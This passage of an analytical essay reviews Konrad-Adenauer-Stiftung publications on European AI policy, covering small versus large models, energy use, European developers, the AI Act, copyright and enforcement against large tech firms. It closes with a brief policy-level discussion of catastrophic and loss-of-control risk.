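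Burchardt would also have Europe build small models for particular purposes, which need less data and electricity. He complains that companies watch the global contest and neglect their own digitalisation. If ChatGPT fails at a task, he says, they assume that nobody can do it and don't consider a small project with DFKI or a Fraunhofer institute. Burchardt's employer would benefit from such projects, but his complaint is consistent with the use of paper lists in German warehouses.

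Hübner, by contrast, wants the gigafactories to open quickly. He also lists expensive computing power, scarce venture capital and a lack of European models among the obstacles to German robotics, although he had just praised developers' access to purely European AI.

Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, is more concerned with money. He says start-ups can raise small sums in the EU but usually have to leave when they need larger ones. German insurers have plenty of capital, and he would change the rules so that they could invest some of it in young companies. He also complains that the cost of electricity makes data centres far more expensive to run in Germany than in the United States.

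Like Burchardt, Glauner doesn't expect a single winner. He compares ChatGPT to a Swiss army knife and thinks many specialised models will exist alongside it, some running on phones or factory machines. If he is right, energy prices for huge data centres matter less than he suggests, at least for those models.

Marvin Schulz, who is responsible for AI in the CDU/CSU parliamentary group, raises nearly all of these concerns in his closing essay for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. He calls data the crude oil of AI and wants faster progress on shared European data spaces, such as the one for health. He sees computing power as the bottleneck and wants European supercomputers as well as partnerships with trustworthy suppliers. He also wants data centres to be efficient, run on renewable energy and reuse their waste heat, and schools to teach AI and cybersecurity. He expects the greatest benefits from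 combining AI with other technologies, such as robotics.

Few of the other contributors would object to this list, but it includes no priorities or funding amounts. His example of European computing capacity, the supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so it also shows how far Europe is from independence.

### Whether small models are enough

The contributors agree on more than their emphasis suggests, but they disagree on whether Europe can concentrate on small specialised models and leave the largest ones to others. Burchardt says Europe also needs large models of its own. Schlag says an industrial firm rarely needs a model with doctorate-level knowledge of biology and would rather have a cheap one that is good enough.

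Schlag objects that good small models are usually derived from large ones. A large model learns more from the same amount of text. In a second step called distillation, developers run the large model on many examples and train a small model to imitate its answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An insurer could have a large model sort 100,000 claims letters and then train a small one on the results. The small model performs much better than it would with ordinary training, and it costs less to run than the large one.

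This is a good argument that somebody has to build large models, but not that Europe must. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller versions of Llama and of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and published the resulting models for anyone to use. A European firm can likewise use a foreign open model to train a smaller one. But OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and a Chinese or American company could stop publishing its best models at any time. The smaller model may also inherit the political slant that worries Schlag.

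Testing the models on real work would settle much of this. Researchers could use discharge letters, insurance claims and decisions by public authorities to compare a leading general model with three small ones: one trained from scratch, one distilled from a foreign open model and one distilled from a European model such as Apertus. They would have to count errors, the staff time needed to find them and the price of computing. If the small models did as well as the general one, Burchardt would be right about most business uses. If the model distilled from the foreign one did better than the one distilled from the European one, the case for a large European model would rest on security of supply and political independence, which performance tests can't measure.

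The users in the volume mostly chose large American models, as ERGO did. That counts somewhat against Burchardt's argument, although they could choose only from what was on the market.

Hardware also makes the distinction between large and small models less clear. Schlag says that not even the best laptop can run a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model needs 140 gigabytes of memory. But developers can store the parameters less precisely, using a method called quantisation, which Schlag also describes. At four bits per parameter, the same model needs 35 gigabytes, and the most expensive laptops of 2025 could run it, though slowly.

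### Electricity

Schlag finds the debate about AI's energy use disproportionate. He says Alps at full load needs as much power as two trains speeding through the Gotthard tunnel. A country's consumption is measured in terawatts and a training run's in megawatts, a difference of more than a millionfold.

The comparison with the trains is fair, but the figure for countries is far too high. Germany uses about 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 57 gigawatts. Even with oil, gas and coal included, its energy use averages only about a third of a terawatt. Schlag may have confused terawatts with terawatt-hours, which measure energy, not power. If Alps draws ten megawatts, Germany's average electricity demand is 5,700 times as high, so the power used to train Apertus is still minor by comparison.

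The American plans are much larger. According to the same Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung volume, OpenAI and Nvidia intend to build data centres with a total of ten gigawatts. At full load, these would use more electricity than Switzerland and more than a sixth of what Germany uses on average. The data centres will be in the United States, where ten gigawatts is about 2% of average demand, and they won't always run at full load. Even so, a plan of this size by one company is not negligible, and Schlag himself says that future training computers will need gigawatts.

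His prediction that each answer will need less energy is better supported. Chips can do more calculations in the same space with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and future hardware might need only the values minus one, zero and one. Total energy consumption can still rise if people use the models more.

Burchardt takes a middle position and argues that people lack the feel for digital consumption that they have for a bath or a car journey. His own example supports this. He says that streaming a film while cooking uses an enormous amount of electricity, but the International Energy Agency estimated in 2020 that an hour of streaming takes about 0.08 kilowatt-hours. That is less than it takes to boil a litre of water, and probably less than the cooking uses.

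### Schlag's forecasts a year later

Schlag's estimate of a six-month lag still describes open models fairly well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable parameters, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures show that open models can stay close to closed ones, but not that universities can build such models, since neither comes from Europe or a public institution.

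In 2025 Schlag said that models were suited to self-contained jobs of no more than a few hours or days, because they stop learning after training and begin each session without remembering the last. That limit no longer holds for every kind of task. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reported that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Each agent may have handled only small parts, but together they completed a project that lasted weeks. Mathematics suits such work because each checked step stays on record, so no agent has to remember everything. Schlag's own example was the many conversations a chief executive has in a year, which leave no such record and can't be checked automatically.

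Schlag also thought that widespread physical uses of AI were many years away, and pointed to self-driving cars, which had taken far longer than expected. Hübner had argued in March 2025 that intelligent robots were already welding, painting and sorting in factories, and that Germany's machine builders and high density of robots gave the country a strong starting position. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. This was a proof of concept, so Schlag may still be right about mass use. It also illustrates an obstacle Hübner had named, the dependence of German robotics on American AI, since the robot on the German carmaker's lines ran on Google's models.

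### What became of the European developers

Hübner named three EU companies that had developed large language models: Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, Mistral in France and Silo AI in Finland.

Lehmhaus (2021), Aleph Alpha's head of communications, called for large multilingual models "Made in Europe" in the KAS paper *In Deutschlands Zukunft vertrauen*. He warned that Europe would otherwise finance other countries' progress, as it had with cloud computing. He thought public spending was far too low, and compared Germany's five billion euros for AI up to 2025 with the billion dollars he said Microsoft had paid for the rights to GPT-3 alone. Microsoft had actually invested that billion in OpenAI as a whole, a year before it licensed the model.

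In late 2023 Aleph Alpha announced more than 500 million dollars in funding, much of it for research, from backers including Bosch, SAP and the retail group Schwarz. Less than a year later it stopped competing with the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and authorities use AI, including models from other suppliers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business model by itself.

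The American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI in 2024 for about 665 million dollars. Mistral continued to build large models and raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025. Most of the money came from ASML, whose machines Hübner had described as indispensable to chip production.

The sale of Silo AI fits Glauner's complaint about capital, though Mistral shows that a European company can raise large sums without being sold. Aleph Alpha fits his complaint less well, because it had wealthy German backers and still found no market for a large model of its own. Its new business resembles what Mader recommends in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung volume, which is to adapt existing models. She cites Parloa, a Berlin company that automates customer service and reached a valuation of a billion dollars in 2025. Parloa builds on OpenAI's models, among others, so part of what its customers pay still goes to the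 United States.

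## How Europe should regulate language models

A company that builds on somebody else's model, as Parloa and ERGO do, is responsible for a product that it can only partly inspect. Kai Zenner wants European law to address this problem. He runs the office of Axel Voss, a CDU member of the European Parliament, and began his career at the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung in Brussels. In his interview for the foundation's 2025 volume, he says that he and Voss wanted the AI Act to cover the whole supply chain, from the developers of models to the companies that sell applications. Developers would have to give companies further down the chain the information those companies need to meet their own legal duties.

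Suppose a city buys software that sorts applications for benefits and runs on an American model. If the law treats this use as high-risk, the city has to find out whether the software disadvantages certain groups. It can test the results, but without information about the training data and known weaknesses it hardly knows where to look, and it can't fix faults in the model. A small software supplier is unlikely to get this information from OpenAI or Google just by asking, which is the best reason to require them by law to provide it.

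### How the AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, though Zenner dates the proposal a year later. The proposal did not deal precisely with general-purpose models. Zenner says that France proposed including them in 2022, when it chaired the negotiations among the member states, and that few members of the European Parliament understood the subject at the time. The release of ChatGPT that November made the subject a priority for leading politicians.

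Zenner recalls that Germany was among the governments that wanted the law to cover the developers of models, while others feared for European start-ups such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Germany's position in November 2023 contradicts this. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a joint paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, welcomed a comprehensive AI law. But the three governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the risks lie in the use of AI and not in the technology. Developers would have published a model card explaining how each model works. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*,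 sanctions would have followed only after repeated breaches.

Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha, to protect, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' stance to pressure from AI companies at home. Taylor Wessing and Agence Europe called the stance a U-turn, so Zenner may be thinking of an earlier phase, or of the CDU, which was then in opposition in Berlin. The model cards would also have given other companies some of the information he wanted. Still, his account leaves out that the German government tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the law.

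The three governments had a point, because the same model can write a birthday poem or help to reject a loan application, and only the second use needs strict rules. But a fault in a model affects every application built on it, and under their proposal thousands of small firms and public authorities would have borne most of the burden of finding it. A critique on Verfassungsblog (2023) called the plan a declaration of lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. That was slightly unfair, given the sanctions for repeated breaches.

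The Commission then suggested a compromise that kept graduated duties but weakened them, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023. According to Hübner's study of AI development, the deal requires developers of foundation models to document them and be open about matters such as the data they used, with stricter documentation and testing duties for models that pose a high risk. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* argues for placing the full burden only on the most important models, because large firms can better afford it and a mistake by a small firm with few customers does less damage. The second reason is weaker for open models, since a company with few paying customers can publish a model that people download worldwide.

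### Whether the Act holds Europe back

Patrick Glauner says the AI Act doesn't help in international competition, but he doesn't name a provision that does harm. Imanol Schlag describes the Act as something like a product liability law and says his team built Apertus within its rules. He thinks avoiding unlawful data may have made the work a little harder, but not decisively so. He adds that third parties already class Apertus as compliant, while it is unclear whether many other models comply.

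Apertus is good evidence that the rules allow a capable model, but it had two universities and a public supercomputer behind it, so it shows little about whether a start-up can afford to comply. Hübner thinks the provisional deal rightly valued safety but gave too little attention to competitiveness, because small companies often lack the means for expensive reporting. He also sees an advantage in one set of rules for the whole EU market. He wrote before the text was final and gives no estimate of the costs. Aljoscha Burchardt complains instead that the Act treats all AI as one kind of large system.

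For now, Zenner would simplify the existing laws and then enforce them properly rather than add new ones. He would rely on technical standards and examples of good practice to limit the paperwork. He hopes that "trustworthy" European AI will sell around the world even if it isn't always the fastest. The users interviewed in the same volume give this hope little support, since Dennis Gankin cares most about performance and ERGO relies on American models. Customers do want legal certainty, but American suppliers can offer it too.

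Rolf Schwartmann, the law professor in Cologne, compares the American approach to a train without brakes. He says Donald Trump has removed nearly all AI regulation, though the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's topic page notes that individual American states have their own rules. In Europe, politicians were already discussing a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to postpone parts of the AI Act. Schwartmann says this would mean giving in to competitors elsewhere. He wonders whether Europe should instead make responsible use possible through its rules, but says he doesn't know.

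He is more confident that stricter rules for riskier uses are sensible, but he exaggerates one benefit. He suggests that a ban on machines rating people's behaviour would ensure that teachers rather than robots give pupils their marks. The Act bans social scoring, but it generally treats software that marks exams or assesses employees as high-risk, so schools and firms may use it under strict conditions.

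A postponement would help companies still waiting for technical standards but penalise those that have already paid to prepare. Leonie Mader wants firms to be able to plan, and for that they need to be certain which rules apply and how authorities will implement them. She also insists that the rules apply to foreign suppliers active in the EU.

When the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung published the volume in 2025, the EU was planning a Digital Omnibus for the end of that year to amend the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A law on cloud computing and AI development was to follow in 2026. The Omnibus was meant to simplify the rules, as Zenner and Mader recommend, while Schwartmann criticises the idea of delaying the AI Act. Companies were still lobbying for a pause in 2026.

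Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* explains that the Commission has to use its enforcement tools for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and that the outcome will depend on its capacity and on political will. This matches Zenner's call for enforcement, but four months after that date, it is too early to judge the results.

### Misuse and copyright

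Schwartmann distinguishes the AI Act, which governs the system, from data protection, copyright and personality rights, which protect people from its misuse. A car likewise needs official approval before it may go on the road, but that approval doesn't entitle its driver to speed through a pedestrian zone. He cites a magazine's fake, AI-generated interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher. Using the tool raised no problems under AI law, but the interview violated Schumacher's personality rights.

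The distinction helps to explain why the AI Act can't settle every dispute about ChatGPT. The distinction is harder to apply when nobody misuses the tool. Schwartmann says AI can infringe rights without any person being in control, and compares it to a dog that bites a passer-by while fetching a stick. The dog's owner is liable, but with a language model the user, the company that built the application and the developer could each count as the owner. Such cases also weaken the three governments' argument of 2023, because a harmful answer to an innocent question comes from the model, not from how someone used it.

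Copyright cases raise the same problem. In the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, Schwartmann sees two questions, whether the model's output results from prohibited training and whether the developer is responsible for it. Some developers deny that their models contain protected works, arguing that training splits texts into tokens that are not individually protected and that only a prompt puts them back together. This is not very convincing, since a novel is protected even though its individual letters are not. It matters more whether the model can reproduce long passages.

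Schwartmann thinks liability could depend on the prompt. The developer looks responsible if a general request is enough to produce a protected text, but more of the responsibility falls on a user who extracts it with tricks. An American court has to decide whether OpenAI can rely on "fair use", a broad exception that allows certain uses without permission. German law has no such category. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had also gone to court, and the case was still open when Schwartmann gave his interview. He said his sense of justice was that authors should share in the proceeds if a company uses their work unlawfully.

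Schlag's team tried to avoid the problem by keeping Apertus from memorising texts. If that worked, the model contains no copies of them. Authors may still object to a company training on their work without payment, even if its model never reproduces a passage.

Some publishers have signed contracts with AI companies instead of suing them. Schwartmann sees this as a problem for media diversity because only large AI companies can afford the deals, publishers become dependent on them without gaining control, and media without a contract may hardly appear in AI answers. A court victory for authors could even strengthen this trend, because the richest developers could most easily pay for licences.

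### Rules for public offices and firms

Public authorities must also comply with the AI Act. In his paper on public administration, Hübner expects many of their tasks to count as high-risk, which can require a costly assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. He asks German supervisory authorities for uniform guidelines and worked examples, and wants Germany not to add to the European requirements. He also wants municipalities to have easy access to "Reallabore", test environments where developers can try out AI under relaxed rules.

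In December 2024 he urged Germany to name the responsible authorities quickly. Almost a year later, according to Mader, Germany was still planning to have the existing regulators for each sector supervise AI as well. She welcomes this approach despite the many authorities involved, because the sectors differ so much.

Hübner also demands that authorities use European AI in critical areas. He warns that a foreign government could force a supplier to switch off its system for political ends. But he is inconsistent about how strict the rule should be. In the summary he says European applications should become the standard, in the main text he wants to push authorities towards them, and in the conclusion he calls for an obligation. An obligation would be a new German rule on top of the European ones. He also doesn't say whether a European application may run on an American model. If it may, the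 foreign supplier can still switch off the model, and if it may not, authorities will have far fewer products to choose from.

Mader's recommendations for firms come in four steps:

1. Experts in each industry should learn about AI, and AI developers should learn about the industries. European skills centres and test environments could therefore specialise by sector. Her example is a winegrower in Swabia, who has more in common with a French winegrower in matters of AI than with a Swabian maker of screws.
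2. The EU should align its general digital laws with the rules for particular sectors, and not only with each other. Mader supports "lead acts", meaning that one law takes precedence where several overlap, and "one-stop shops", which let a firm deal with a single authority.
3. Companies that want to follow the rules but lack money should get help, for instance through publicly funded computing centres or by joining forces with other companies.
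4. Public bodies should release more data, especially on health. German authorities already share their experience with language models in an online "marketplace of AI possibilities", and Mader suggests adding examples from private firms.

The second step would probably help hospitals and insurers most, because they must follow medical or financial rules as well as the AI Act and the GDPR. It conflicts somewhat with the first, because Mader wants to keep supervision close to each sector but also to examine whether the EU could combine supervision of its digital laws. A single contact point could reconcile the two if it sent questions to the right specialists, though a firm would gain little if those specialists then disagreed.

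### Enforcement against large technology companies

Mader also calls for the EU to enforce two laws that predate the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms answerable for illegal content and wider risks to society. She refers to the KAS paper "Durchsetzen statt Nachgeben", whose English version is titled *Doubling Down, not Backing Down*. In it, von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev (2025) take a much tougher line than the rest of the foundation's material. They see the large American technology companies as political actors that threaten European democracy, and complain that these companies treat even fines of billions of euros as a cost of doing business.

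The paper proposes three instruments. The first is to restrict access to the European market. Under the DSA, a national court can temporarily suspend a platform only if other powers have failed and the breach involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, so the paper proposes that the EU consider permanent bans for election interference, espionage or foreign propaganda. The GDPR can also restrict access, as when Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The second instrument is to break up companies such as Google. The third is the EU's 2023 anti-coercion instrument, which would allow trade restrictions if the United States tried to force Europe to drop its rules.

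The paper also recommends closer cooperation between the Commission's departments, a special committee in the European Parliament, alliances with other democracies and more money for enforcement, perhaps from levies on the companies.

Most of this concerns social networks, search engines and online advertising. It matters for language models mainly because large companies can favour their own models. Glauner says that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, wants ChatGPT to work inside its own software and cloud. A European supplier might then lose customers even with a better model. But "Gatekeepers in the Cloud", a 2026 Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung study, found that the DMA had remained largely ineffective for cloud services because lawmakers had designed it for platforms.

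Von Thun and his colleagues are right that companies have little reason to obey rules that nobody enforces. They are less convincing on the consequences of a confrontation. They report that the United States sold Europe digital services worth 283 billion dollars in 2021, twice as much as it bought. This gives Europe leverage, but it also means that European firms and offices rely on these services. Shutting American cloud providers out of public contracts, one of the measures they mention, would hurt authorities that have no equivalent replacement. The threat would be more credible if Europe built alternatives first.

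### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The publications say little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Hübner mentions warnings of an all-powerful AI that takes decisions away from people, and comparisons with the atomic bomb. He finds such language exaggerated and closer to science fiction, but thinks it stands for real developments such as job losses, manipulative deepfakes and uncontrollable drones. Of these, only the drones have much to do with the original warning, since people who fear that humans could lose control of AI usually mean it literally.

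Elsewhere in the study, Hübner notes that AI can help to develop medicines but also toxic substances, and that an order by President Biden was meant to prevent its use for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He doesn't return to this danger in his recommendations.

Zenner remembers two camps at the start of the debate. One warned that superintelligence was imminent. The other believed it would never arrive and wanted to concentrate on disinformation, deepfakes and hidden discrimination. He says Voss and the CDU took a pragmatic course, acknowledging the dangers of deepfakes but aiming above all to secure Europe's share of the economic benefits. The division into two camps leaves out people who consider superintelligence possible but uncertain, and who may still want developers to test for dangerous abilities as a precaution.

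The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's topic page describes "strong AI", which could perform almost any mental task a human can, as a long-term research goal. Its table of risks covers disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, changes to jobs, the power of a few companies, and legal and ethical questions about autonomous systems. The page discusses human oversight in connection with weapons, but doesn't consider whether people could lose control of a general-purpose model. Mader's chapter on business models cites the *International AI Safety Report 2025* only on false statements by language models, although the report also discusses loss of control.

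There are good reasons to concentrate on present harms. They have identifiable victims, such as the New Hampshire voters who received the fake Biden calls. Courts and authorities can use existing laws, and it is possible to check whether a measure works. Nobody can say with confidence how likely a loss of control is. A German political foundation can also do more to improve election rules or public offices than to change Californian laboratories. Some measures address both kinds of risk, since a developer that has to document and test its model may find discrimination as well as more dangerous behaviour.

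The AI Act itself provides the main argument against leaving the larger risks aside. During the negotiations, lawmakers moved from "high" to "systemic" risk as the basis for the stricter duties on models, as Kutterer (2024) describes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. These duties depend on the model and not only on its use. That makes sense for a danger such as help with making poisons, because a criminal won't register a high-risk application, and the model has to be tested before release. The topic page explains the Act through four levels of risk for applications and doesn't mention the separate rules for models, so a politician who relied on it would miss the part of the law most relevant to severe risks.

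The distinction between weak and strong AI is also a poor way to judge how dangerous a system is. A system can do serious damage without matching humans at everything, and AI agents have already completed a 24-day mathematical project. Von Thun and colleagues mention AI safety, but they count it among the harms caused by the size and market power of technology companies. Breaking up those companies wouldn't make a dangerous model safe, and it could leave authorities with more developers to watch.

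The systemic-risk rules also have weaknesses. Kutterer points out that a highly capable model doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk, that benchmarks are uncertain, and that supervising advanced models takes a lot of money and effort. Von Thun and his colleagues reported in early 2025 that unfilled posts and a lack of resources were already hampering the AI Act. If the Commission can't hire people who can check a developer's tests, it will have to trust the developer's results, and supervision will come close to the self-regulation that Germany, France and Italy proposed in 2023.
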